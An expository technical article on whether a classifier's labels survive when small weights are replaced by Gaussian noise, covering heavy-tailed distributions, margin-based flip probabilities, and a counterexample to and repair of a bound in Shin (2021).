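# Heavy-tailed weights and whether a neural network's predictions survive random noise

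## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It does this through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the network classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly. The trained network may have thousands or billions of weights, which usually differ greatly in size.

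That inequality suggests an experiment in which the few largest weights keep their trained values and random numbers replace the rest. If the classifier still assigns the same labels, the exact values of the replaced weights did not matter for those labels, and a much shorter description of the network would be enough. The outcome should depend in part on how far the largest weights exceed the rest, which is why heavy-tailed distributions are relevant. In these probability distributions, very large values are rare but far more common than under the bell curve.

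The question comes from Shin (2021), in *Compressing Heavy-Tailed Weight Matrices for Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*. Shin's main aim was a guarantee about the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training examples and on new ones. Existing theory gives better guarantees for networks that can be described with few numbers, and a weight matrix with a few dominant entries looks easy to describe that way. Shin also coined the term *resilient classification* to mean that as the tail of the weight distribution grows heavier, one can replace more of the weights with Gaussian random numbers without affecting the classification result. This definition combines the claim that the predicted labels stay the same after the replacement with the claim that heavier tails allow more weights to be replaced, and either could be true without the other. Shin gives a bound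 on the error in a single random matrix and tests on trained image classifiers, but describes the analysis of resilient classification as heuristic.

### A layer small enough to compute by hand

A network's weights are arranged in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x and returns a list z = Wx, where the weight matrix W has one row for each output and one column for each input, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Most layers also add a constant to each output, and all but the last usually apply a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The example below omits both the constants and the nonlinear function.

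In a classifier's last layer, each row belongs to a class. The inputs are features, numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the photograph, and the outputs are scores called logits. Take three classes, four features and the input x = (2, 1, 1, 1):

| Class | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| dog | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
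| bird | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The cat logit is 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 3.4. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the number for class i is e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Here cat gets about 83 percent, dog 11 and bird 6.

Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted label is the class with the highest logit, and one can study it without computing exponentials. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, here 3.4 − 1.4 = 2.0. Keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the network's confidence, because a change to the weights can change the percentages a good deal while cat still has the highest logit.

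### Replacing the small weights

The operation begins with a threshold τ > 0. An entry of W is large if its absolute value is above τ, and small otherwise. Let B be the matrix that keeps the large entries of W and has zeros everywhere else, and let A be the matrix that keeps the small entries in the same way, so that W = A + B. The operation discards A and replaces each small entry with an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance t. If G is a matrix of standard Gaussian numbers (mean zero, variance one), the new entry in row i and column j is √t · G_ij. We call these new entries the replacement noise.

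With τ = 0.5, the example keeps three weights out of twelve. A variance of t = 0.04 means a standard deviation of 0.2, about the typical size of the small entries. One possible draw gives this matrix, with the logits for the same input:

| Class | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | **1.5** | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| dog | 0.2 | **1.2** | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
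| bird | 0.1 | −0.2 | **0.9** | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The label is still cat, but the margin has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.6. The large entries alone give logits of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9, a margin of 1.8, so 0.2 of the drop is the lost signal that the small entries had supplied. The random numbers removed the other 0.2, though a different draw might have added to the margin instead.

For some other inputs, the replacement changes the label. For x = (1, 1.5, 1, 1), the original matrix gives cat 2.0, dog 1.9 and bird 0.95, so cat wins narrowly. The replaced matrix gives 1.45, 1.8 and 0.9, and the label changes to dog. Both matrices are the same as in the previous example, so it makes little sense to call a matrix resilient without saying on which inputs.

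Shin's notation differs in two small ways from the notation used here. First, the theoretical model has only positive weights, so its threshold applies to the weight itself rather than its absolute value. Second, the formula is W(t) = √t·G + B, where G is a full matrix, so it also adds noise to the large entries. In the experiments, however, Shin leaves the retained entries unchanged, as in the table above.

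Results about three similar, more familiar operations do not automatically apply to this one. One is pruning, which sets the small entries to zero and so amounts to using B alone. It loses the signal in A but adds no noise.

Quantization rounds all the weights to a coarse grid, including the large ones. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.5 would turn the cat row into 1.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and move the dog row's large weight from 1.2 to 1.0. No weight moves by more than half a grid step, and each rounded value still depends on the original. Replacing a weight, by contrast, discards everything about its old value except that it was small.

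Noise in the input changes x but not W, so the change is multiplied by the large weights. If the first feature rises by 0.2, its weight of 1.5 raises the cat logit by 0.3. A network that tolerates replacement noise well could therefore tolerate input noise badly.

### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of a value beyond x falls as x grows. The moment of order r is the average of |w|^r, so order one gives the average size of a weight, and order two gives the variance when the mean is zero. Four families of distributions matter for weights, and they differ in which moments are finite.

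| Distribution | Probability of a size above x, for large x | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | falls roughly like e^(−x²/2σ²) | all |
| Laplace | e^(−x/b) | all |
| Pareto, tail index α | (w_m/x)^α | order r only if r < α |
| Lévy α-stable, α below 2 | about constant × x^(−α) | order r only if r < α |

Here σ is the Gaussian's standard deviation, b sets the width of the Laplace distribution, and w_m is the smallest value the Pareto distribution allows. A power law needs this minimum because its density would otherwise grow without limit near zero.

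The choice of distribution strongly affects how many very large entries a matrix has. If a matrix has a million independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation one, on average about 0.6 of them exceed 5 in absolute value and practically none exceed 10. For Laplace entries with the same standard deviation, the averages are about 850 and 0.7. For entries from a Pareto law of tail index 3, given random signs and scaled the same way, they are about 1,500 and 190. Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 therefore reduces the Laplace count by a factor of more than a thousand, but the Pareto count only by a factor of eight.

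Shin calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its moment-generating function, the average of e^(λw), is infinite for every positive λ. The *powerlaw* paper (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2014) equivalently defines a heavy tail as one that is not exponentially bounded. By this standard the Laplace distribution is not heavy-tailed, although its tail is much heavier than a Gaussian's. The log-normal distribution, which describes a number whose logarithm is Gaussian, is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite. Heavy-tailed is therefore a broader term than power law, though many authors use the two as synonyms.

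A distribution is Lévy α-stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The index α is greater than 0 and at most 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian and all its moments are finite. Below 2 it has a power-law tail and infinite variance, and at α = 1 or less it has no finite mean either. The Cauchy distribution is the symmetric case with α = 1, and the average of a thousand independent Cauchy draws is as widely scattered as a single draw.

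Machine learning researchers are interested in stable laws because training adds up many partly random steps, and sums of heavy-tailed terms tend toward stable laws much as ordinary sums tend toward the Gaussian. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses symmetric stable laws to model the randomness in those steps, not the finished weights. Shin cites the hypothesis that the weights themselves end up near a stable law, but the generalization bound assumes only a power-law tail. The distinction matters because a Pareto distribution can have any positive tail index, whereas a stable law other than the Gaussian must have one below 2. If a layer's weights had a tail index of 3, they could not come from a stable distribution.

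An actual weight matrix has finitely many entries, so its sample variance is finite even when the distribution used to model them has infinite variance. Newman makes a similar point about the mean in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. One can always compute the average of a sample, but if the distribution has no finite mean, an occasional enormous value dominates the average and makes it a poor guide to what another sample would give. The sample variance behaves the same way when α is 2 or less.

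### Two ways to write the exponent

Papers on power laws use the letter α for two different numbers. In the table above, α is the tail index, the exponent in the probability of exceeding x:

P(|w| > x) ≈ constant × x^(−α)

Differentiating the probability of exceeding x, which falls as x^(−α), gives a density that falls as x^(−α−1). Newman and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, start from the density and write it as x^(−α), so their α is always one more than the tail index. In Newman's example of a million artificial numbers, the density exponent is 2.5, and the probability of exceeding x falls with an exponent of 1.5.

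Confusing the density exponent with the tail index can lead to wrong conclusions about whether the mean or variance is finite. A density exponent of 2.5, for example, means a tail index of 1.5, so the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. Someone who read 2.5 as the tail index would wrongly conclude that the variance is finite. The mean is infinite when the density exponent is at most 2 (a tail index of at most 1), and the variance is infinite when it is at most 3 (a tail index of at most 2).

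The usual estimation formula makes the offset visible. Given n observations x_1, …, x_n above a minimum x_min, Clauset and colleagues estimate the density exponent as

1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Without the leading 1, the formula estimates the tail index. The *powerlaw* package follows Clauset and colleagues and reports the density exponent. Shin fits the trained weights with that package, but the formulas in the main text of Shin's paper use the tail index, so the fitted values must be reduced by 1 before they go into those formulas.

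### Heavy-tailed entries and heavy-tailed spectra

So far "heavy-tailed" has described the individual numbers in a matrix, but much of the research on trained networks applies the word to a matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. If x ranges over all vectors of length one, the outputs Wx form an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and a matrix has a heavy-tailed spectrum when these squares follow a power law.

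Matrices with the same singular values can have very different entries. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) both have singular values 2 and 0. At a threshold of τ = 1.5, replacement leaves the only nonzero entry of the first matrix in place but removes every entry of the second.

A large matrix can likewise have singular values that follow a power law but entries with no power-law tail. This happens when its stretching directions are random, because each entry then mixes contributions from many directions. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) report this combination in trained networks, where the spectra are strongly heavy-tailed but the entries are not. They also note that independent entries with sufficiently heavy power-law tails produce a heavy-tailed spectrum. The converse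 does not hold, so a power law in the spectrum is not evidence of one in the entries.

Mathematicians study matrices with heavy-tailed entries in their own right. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights*, analyse a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are drawn independently from a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, including symmetric stable laws with α below 2. They find that heavy-tailed weights, unlike light-tailed ones, create strong correlations among the layer's outputs. Their result is about random weights, before any training.

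Shin's argument belongs with this entry-based work because the threshold τ acts on individual weights. Part of its motivation was Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's finding that networks with heavier-tailed spectra tend to score better on test data. Shin acknowledges that this finding concerns spectra rather than individual weights, and leaves the relation between the two as an open problem.

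## When one layer's label survives: margin, lost signal and added noise

In the three-class example, one draw of random numbers kept the label cat for the first input and changed it to dog for the second. We can't tell from a single draw how much of that was luck. For the last layer alone, we can calculate the exact probability that a label survives, because the trained matrix W and the list of features h from the earlier layers are fixed, and only the new Gaussian numbers are random.

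### The margin after the replacement

Let y be the predicted label and k any other class. The margin between them is the difference between their logits, m_k = (Wh)_y − (Wh)_k. Since W = A + B, it has two parts:

m_k = r_k + a_k, where r_k = (Bh)_y − (Bh)_k and a_k = (Ah)_y − (Ah)_k

The remaining margin, r_k, comes from the large entries, so the replacement does not change it. The lost signal, a_k, comes from the small entries. If a_k is negative, the small entries were helping class k, and removing them widens the gap. If the layer also adds a constant to each logit, r_k includes the difference between the two constants.

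Next comes the noise. Each replaced position j in row y adds √t · G_yj · h_j to y's logit, a Gaussian number with variance t·h_j². Independent Gaussian numbers add up to another Gaussian number, and their variances add too. Rows y and k receive separate random numbers, so the noise in the margin has mean zero and variance

s_k² = t (‖h on y's replaced positions‖² + ‖h on k's replaced positions‖²)

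Here ‖h on …‖² means the sum of the squared features at those positions. A replaced weight that multiplies a feature of zero therefore adds no noise. The new margin is m_k − a_k + s_k·ξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian number, and class k overtakes y when this falls below zero:

P(k overtakes y) = Φ(−r_k / s_k)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The label survives exactly when no class overtakes y.

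In the cat example, the remaining margin over dog was 1.8. The squared features at the replaced positions add up to 3 in the cat row and 6 in the dog row, so with t = 0.04 the noise has standard deviation √(0.04 × 9) = 0.6. Dog overtakes cat with probability Φ(−3), or in about 0.13 percent of draws. For the second input, the original margin was 0.1 and the lost signal was 0.4, which leaves a margin of −0.3. The label changes mainly because of this lost signal, since dog already leads on the large entries alone. With the noise added, dog beats cat in about 71 percent of draws.

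This derivation holds whether the entries of W come from a Gaussian, a power law or no distribution at all, and the tail index does not appear in it. Heavy tails can help only through r_k and s_k, for instance if a few very large entries supply most of the margin. Bounds that treat W itself as random, such as Shin's, need assumptions that this derivation does not.

The flip probability is for one input over many draws of the noise. In practice, the same draw is used for every input. Averaging the flip probabilities over a test set gives the expected share of changed labels, but the share in a particular draw can be well above or below it, because the same noise shifts the outputs for many inputs in similar directions.

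### An example with 64 features

Suppose the last layer receives 64 features, all equal to 1, and each row of its weight matrix has 6 large entries and 58 small ones. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 replaces the small entries, so t = 0.01. The noise in the margin between two classes then has variance 0.01 × (58 + 58) = 1.16 and standard deviation of about 1.08.

| Remaining margin r_k | r_k / s_k | Probability that k overtakes y |
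|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.64 | about 2 in a million |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | about 8 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 50 percent |
| −1.6 | −1.49 | about 93 percent |

The flip probability falls very fast once the remaining margin is several times the noise. With a remaining margin of 5, the standard deviation of each new weight could rise from 0.1 to 0.15 before the flip probability reached one in a thousand.

The case in the last row of the table can occur even when the original margin is large. If every small entry is +0.1 in row y and −0.1 in row k, together these entries contribute 58 × 0.1 + 58 × 0.1 = 11.6 to the margin, and the replacement removes that contribution. If the original margin was 10, more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise, the remaining margin is −1.6 and the label usually changes.

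The figure of 11.6 is also the worst case for weights of this size. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) showed that if every weight in the last layer may move by up to ε, the margin between two classes changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute features. With ε = 0.1 and the 58 replaced positions, that limit is 11.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the margin by only 1.08. The gap widens as layers get larger, because an aligned sum grows in proportion to the number of weights while a random sum grows with its square root. The effect of discarding small weights therefore depends on whether their contributions to the margin add up or cancel, as well as on their size. A later section examines evidence that small weights in trained networks carry learned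 information.

### A limit that covers any change to the logits

The overall size of the change in the logits can be enough to show that the label survives, even if we don't know how the change arose. Let γ be the margin between the predicted label's logit and the next-largest logit, and let Δ be the vector of changes to the logits. If the Euclidean norm ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below γ/√2, the label cannot flip.

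The label flips only if some class k gains at least γ on y, so that Δ_k − Δ_y ≥ γ. Since (Δ_k − Δ_y)² ≤ 2(Δ_k² + Δ_y²) ≤ 2‖Δ‖², a flip requires ‖Δ‖ ≥ γ/√2. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove this bound for any classifier and show that the constant 1/√2 is the largest possible. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers y's logit by γ/2 and raises the runner-up's by γ/2, and its norm is γ/√2.

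For the first cat input, γ is 2.0 and the limit is about 1.41. The draw changed the three logits by −0.4, 0 and 0.4. This change has a norm of about 0.57, which is below the limit, so the label had to survive. For the second input, the change had a norm of about 0.56, which is above the limit of 0.07, so the label was not guaranteed to survive.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already applied this rule to changes in the input in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. That use requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the logits can move per unit of change in the input. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if such a limit is known and small. The same holds for changes to the weights, since multiplying the whole last layer by ten makes every small entry, as well as every margin, ten times larger.

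Shin uses the γ/√2 rule in the proof of the generalization bound to turn a limit on the error in the logits into a statement about labels. The algebra in that step has a stray factor of γ inside a squared term, but the conclusion is correct, as the argument above proves.

To apply the rule to replacement, we can compare the total change (lost signal plus noise) with the original margin, or we can start from the logits that B alone produces and compare only the noise with the remaining margin. Comparing the total change with the remaining margin would count the lost signal twice.

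### More than two classes

With many classes, y has many competitors, and each has its own remaining margin. The noise terms are not independent, because every comparison includes the noise in row y. A union bound gets around this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent, so

P(label changes) ≤ Σ_k Φ(−r_k / s_k), summed over all k other than y

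The probability is also at least the largest single term. In the 64-feature example, if y has a remaining margin of 5 over every other class, the upper bound is about 0.0015 percent for 10 classes and 0.17 percent for 1,000.

The γ/√2 rule does much worse here because the norm of the noise grows with the number of classes. Each logit receives noise of variance 0.58, so the noise across all logits has a typical norm of 2.4 for 10 classes and 24 for 1,000. The rule therefore requires remaining margins of about 3.4 and 34. It covers the worst case, in which the whole change falls on the two classes that determine the margin, whereas independent noise spreads over all classes.

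The sum has to include classes that started well behind, because the original runner-up may not be the nearest competitor once some signal is lost. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, a paper on networks that tolerate memory errors, train for a wide margin over every class for a similar reason. How much this matters depends on the size of the change. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) covers rounding differences that move a language model's logits by about 0.026, far less than the usual gap between second and third place, so checking only the runner-up was enough. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied much larger changes and found that flips to a third candidate become relatively more common as compression gets coarser.

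### The same formula outside its assumptions

The normal tail is exact for replacement in one layer because the noise is Gaussian by construction. Researchers have also tried the formula on quantized networks, where rounding errors pass through many layers and the resulting error may not be Gaussian.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested it on reward models, which score candidate answers so that a system can pick the better one. They rounded the weights to four bits, measured the standard deviation σ of the change in the margin, and predicted that a decision with margin m would flip with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9 percent of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in every combination, typically by 20 to 45 percent. For language models that judge answers by writing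 a verdict, it sometimes predicted too few. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6 percent of decisions would flip, and 37.6 percent did. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a closer fit, but it fitted σ to the flips themselves. Its Gaussian curve differed from the observed flip rates by 0.1 percentage points on average in one model and 0.8 in another.

These results support using the ratio of margin to noise to judge which labels are at risk. They support the exact probabilities less strongly, and they leave out the lost signal almost entirely. Felicio found that compression shrank fragile margins about as often as it widened them, with a median share of 50.4 percent across 372 compressed models. Replacing the small entries is more likely to shrink the margin than widen it, because the predicted label is the class with the highest total, so those entries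 are more likely to have helped it than hurt it, even if they are random.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for counting changed labels. In one of Shewale and colleagues' models, 119 of 2,985 decisions flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy changed by only 0.03 percentage points. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found that rounding changed a much larger language model's top choice for the next piece of text at 8 to 13 percent of positions, depending on the text, while its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points.

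### Noise compared with zeros

For a fixed matrix, the mean squared change in the margin is a_k² under pruning, which sets the small entries to zero, and a_k² + s_k² under replacement, which swaps them for mean-zero noise. The noise can therefore only add to the mean squared error.

Suppose the small entries in a row are independent draws with mean zero and variance v, and let h_S be the part of h on the replaced positions. Setting these entries to zero changes the logit by an amount whose mean square is v‖h_S‖². Replacing them with independent noise of variance t raises the mean square to (v + t)‖h_S‖². If the noise has the same variance as the entries it replaces, then t = v and the mean squared error is double what it is when they are set to zero.

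Labels behave a little differently from squared errors. Pruning involves no chance, so the label survives if every r_k is positive and changes if any is negative. Noise can change a label that survives pruning, and occasionally preserves one that pruning would change, as in the 29 percent of draws in which cat still beats dog for the second input. In a single layer, surviving noise is the more demanding test, because a label that survives more than half of the draws must have a positive remaining margin over every class and therefore also survives pruning.

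The test in Shin's experiments is even more demanding, because the noise has the mean and standard deviation of the whole weight matrix, including the large entries, and the threshold is that standard deviation. If the entries were Gaussian with mean zero, those within one standard deviation of zero would have only 29 percent of the full variance, and noise of the full variance would make the mean squared error 4.4 times that of pruning. For Laplace entries, which have a heavier tail, the factor is about 5.5. A layer that keeps its labels under this noise therefore has larger margins than pruning would require, though a layer that loses them might still have kept them under pruning.

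In an earlier experiment, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019, *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*) trained small image classifiers, then froze the weights with the smallest final magnitudes either at zero or at their random starting values. They reset the other weights to their starting values and retrained them. Freezing at zero gave significantly better accuracy, except perhaps when they froze nearly all the weights. The calculation also favours zeros, but in this experiment the retrained weights could adapt to the frozen ones. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that most of the frozen weights had been moving toward zero during the first round of training, so zero was closer to their trained values than their starting points were.

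## The error bound for one random heavy-tailed matrix

For a given matrix and input, we can compute the lost signal by multiplying the small entries by the features. Shin tries to bound it without using the individual entries, by treating W as a random draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. The technique of swapping small entries for Gaussian noise comes from random matrix theory, where it serves a different purpose.

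### Gaussian replacement in Lévy matrices

Aggarwal, Lopatto and Yau (2018), in *GOE Statistics for Lévy Matrices*, studied large symmetric N × N matrices with heavy-tailed entries. The entries on and above the diagonal are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric about zero and has a power-law tail. The tail index α is below 2, so the variance is infinite. Dividing every draw by N^(1/α) keeps the typical row sum about the same size as N grows.

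The paper examines whether neighbouring eigenvalues of a Lévy matrix are spaced as they are in the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE), the standard model of a symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries. For entries with finite variance, the existing method is to add a little Gaussian noise to the matrix, prove that the noisy matrix has GOE statistics, and then show that the noise did not change those statistics. The last step matches the means and variances of the entries, which is impossible when the variance is infinite.

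Aggarwal, Lopatto and Yau therefore replaced the small entries instead of adding noise to them. Small entries are bounded, so their variance is finite. The cutoff is N^(−ν), where ν must be between 1/(4 − α) and 1/(4 − 2α) and below 1/2. For α = 1.5 and N = 10,000, ν = 0.45 is valid. A typical entry is then about 0.002, the cutoff is about 0.016, and roughly 5 percent of the entries exceed it, up to a constant factor.

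The noise is √t times a GOE matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/N, so the off-diagonal noise entries have variance t/N. Here t is chosen so that t/N equals the variance of the small entries. This makes t of order N^(−(2−α)ν), which shrinks to zero as N grows.

The small and large parts of the matrix are not independent, because a position that holds a large entry has a zero in the small part. The proof therefore uses two cutoffs, N^(−ν) and a higher one, N^(−ρ). For each entry, random yes-or-no labels first decide whether it is small, intermediate or very large, and a separate draw then supplies its value. Once we know the labels, the values are independent. The higher cutoff keeps the very large entries few enough to treat separately. A single cutoff could not both separate out the small entries and keep the very large ones that few for every α below 2.

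The comparison then moves gradually from the noisy matrix to the original one and tracks the average of certain functions that determine the matrix's eigenvalue statistics. The change in this average can be expanded in powers of the small entries. The odd powers cancel because the entries are symmetric about zero, and the second powers cancel because the variances match. The fourth powers remain, but the cutoff makes their total go to zero as N grows.

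### Equal statistics do not mean equal outputs

This argument compares averages over many random matrices and shows that the two kinds of matrix have the same eigenvalue statistics in the limit of large N. In *Eigenvector Statistics of Lévy Matrices*, Aggarwal, Lopatto and Marcinek (2020) used the same replacement for eigenvectors. They also compared averages, in this case of polynomials in the squared eigenvector components.

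Two random objects can have the same distribution and still differ greatly in any one draw. Suppose the small entries of W are Gaussian with variance t, and we replace them with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variance. The old and new matrices then have the same distribution, so no statistical test could distinguish them. Yet each replaced entry has changed by a random amount of variance 2t, and the lost signal is as large as before. Similarly, two copies of an untrained network with different random starting weights have the same distribution but give different outputs for the same photograph.

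The two purposes also call for different choices of t. Preserving the statistics requires noise with the same variance as the entries it replaces, but the outputs of one matrix stay closest to their old values when the variance is zero, as the comparison with pruning showed.

Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) proved a similar comparison for whole networks in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the weights of a random network, layer by layer, with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance. They showed that the average of a smooth function of the output changes by at most a constant times the sum of 1/√(width) over the hidden layers. The original weights must be independent, with mean zero and a finite third moment, which rules out power laws with a tail index of 3 or less. This result, too, is about the distribution of outputs over random untrained networks.

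Shin credits the Lévy-matrix work with inspiring the compression method, but needs a stronger result because a guarantee about labels requires Wx and W(t)x to be close for the same W and the same x. Shin therefore proves a separate bound on the error from replacing a single matrix W with W(t).

### Shin's proposition and its proof

Shin assumes that all entries of W are independent draws from a Pareto distribution, so they are all positive. The difference between the original and the replaced matrix is A − √t G. For a fixed vector v of inputs and a fixed vector u of output weights, the error is the single number

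uᵀ(A − √t G)v = Σ u_i v_j (A_ij − √t G_ij), summed over all positions i, j

If u has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, this is the change in output i. If u has a 1 for class y, a −1 for class k and zeros elsewhere, it is the amount by which the margin of y over k shrinks. Shin's Proposition 1.1 limits the probability that the error is large. In the form that the appendix derives, it states that

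P(|uᵀ(A − √t G)v| > s) ≤ 3 exp(−s² / (2(τ² + t)‖u‖²‖v‖²))

The right-hand side depends on the lengths of u and v but not on the number of entries in the matrix. If the bound were correct, errors from a million replaced entries would mostly cancel, even though all the entries are positive.

The proof writes a_ij for the product u_i v_j and has four main steps.

1. For any λ > 0, the probability that a random number X exceeds s is at most the average of e^(λX) divided by e^(λs). This is the exponential form of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive random number can be far above its average.
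2. Every small entry is at most τ, so the proof replaces A_ij with τ. The contribution of the small entries is then at most exp(λτ Σ a_ij), which is no longer random.
3. The Gaussian part has an exact formula. The average of e^(λX) for a mean-zero Gaussian X with variance V is e^(λ²V/2), and here V = t Σ a_ij².
4. To make the two parts look alike, the proof uses the inequality e^x ≤ e^(1 + x²/2), which holds for every x. It then chooses the λ that gives the smallest bound.

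The mistake is in the fourth step. With x = λτ Σ a_ij, the inequality gives

exp(1 + λ²τ² (Σ a_ij)² / 2)

but Shin's next line has Σ a_ij² in place of (Σ a_ij)². The square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. If all n products a_ij are equal, the square of their sum is n times as large as the sum of their squares. For an N × N matrix, n = N², so this step can understate the exponent by a factor of N².

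The second step also requires a_ij to be positive or zero, which Shin does not state. Otherwise, replacing A_ij with τ does not increase a_ij A_ij. In a comparison between two classes, u has one positive and one negative component, so if the features are positive, half of the nonzero a_ij are negative.

Some smaller slips affect only the constants. The proof covers errors in one direction, and covering both would double the probability. Setting the bound equal to a failure probability η, with s = ε‖u‖‖v‖, gives τ² + t = ε²/(2 ln(3/η)). The main text gives twice this value, and the end of the appendix gives four times it.

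### A counterexample

The proposition itself is false. For a counterexample, take a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are independent Pareto draws with tail index 3 and minimum 1, and set τ = 2 and t = 1. Let every component of u and v be 1/√10, so that both vectors have length one and every a_ij is 1/10.

About 87.5 percent of the entries are small. The average of A_ij, counting the large entries as zeros, is 1.125. Since uᵀAv is the sum of a hundred such entries divided by ten, it averages 11.25. The Gaussian noise has mean zero and standard deviation 1, so it rarely cancels a value that large. The proposition states that the error exceeds 10 with probability at most 0.00014, but the true probability is about 0.87.

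For an N × N matrix with the same kind of flat vectors, the average error is 1.125N, or about 112 for N = 100 and 1,125 for N = 1,000. The claimed bound stays the same. The error grows because positive numbers cannot cancel one another, and mean-zero noise does not offset their total.

Using the correct expression in the fourth step would give a valid bound when all the a_ij are nonnegative, but the bound wouldn't be useful. It would allow errors of order τN for flat vectors, which we already know because no small entry exceeds τ.

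### A bound that does hold

The bound becomes correct if the small entries are independent and distributed symmetrically about zero. The Lévy-matrix argument also assumes this symmetry, which Shin's positive entries lack.

For a symmetric entry and any number c, the average of e^(cA_ij) equals the average of cosh(cA_ij), because x and −x are equally likely. Since |A_ij| ≤ τ and cosh(x) ≤ e^(x²/2), this average is at most e^(c²τ²/2). Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound for any mean-zero random number between −τ and τ, even if it is not symmetric.

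Now set c = λa_ij. For independent entries, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so the exponents add up to λ²τ² Σ a_ij² / 2. This is the sum of squares that Shin's proof needed. Including the Gaussian factor, choosing the best λ and counting errors in both directions gives

P(|uᵀ(A − √t G)v| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / (2(τ² + t)‖u‖²‖v‖²))

The signs of u and v no longer matter, because only their squares appear. The constant is also slightly better than Shin's.

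Suppose the earlier layer with 64 features, all equal to 1, has ten classes, and the small entries are independent, symmetric and at most 0.1 in absolute value, with t = 0.01. For the margin between two classes, ‖u‖² = 2 and ‖v‖² = 64, so the bound is 2 exp(−s²/5.12). A given margin therefore moves by more than 10 with probability below 7 in a billion. The probability that any of the 45 pairwise margins moves that much is at most about 3 in ten million. If none does, every label with an original margin above 10 stays the same.

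The repaired bound is consistent with the earlier example in which the small entries of this layer were arranged to contribute 11.6 to a margin. It implies that independent symmetric entries would almost never be arranged that way.

A similar bound can also hold for positive entries if the noise has the right mean. Let μ be the mean of A_ij. If we add μ to every entry of the replacement matrix, the error at each position is A_ij − μ, apart from the noise. This error has mean zero and lies in an interval of length τ, so the general form of Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound with τ²/4 in place of τ². In the 10 × 10 example, the probability of an error above 10 falls from 87 percent to less than one in ten billion.

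This correction is unnecessary for labels in the last layer, because a mean shared by all the entries moves every logit by the same amount and cancels when we compare two classes. If the entries are independent draws from one positive distribution, the difference A_yj − A_kj is symmetric about zero and no larger than τ. The inequality in Shin's proposition therefore holds for these comparisons, although the proof does not establish it. The missing mean matters more in earlier layers, where the same shift in every output can change what the later layers compute.

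### The tail index is missing from the bound

The repaired bound depends on the threshold τ but not on the tail index α. It holds equally for power-law entries, Gaussian entries and entries spread evenly between −τ and τ. Shin bases resilient classification on Proposition 1.1, but neither the original proposition nor the repaired one shows that heavier tails help.

The tail affects the typical error because it affects the variance σ² of the small entries. For independent mean-zero entries, the mean squared error is exactly (σ² + t)‖u‖²‖v‖². When τ is far above the size of a typical entry, σ² is much smaller than τ². Bernstein's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's by using the variance, then gives a sharper bound as long as no single product u_i v_j dominates.

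This refinement does not favour heavy tails either. For Pareto entries with random signs, a minimum size of 1 and τ = 100, the variance of the small entries is about 3 when α = 3 and 27 when α = 1.5, so the heavier tail makes the typical lost signal three times as large. In this example, any advantage of heavy tails must come from the large entries, whose number depends on α.

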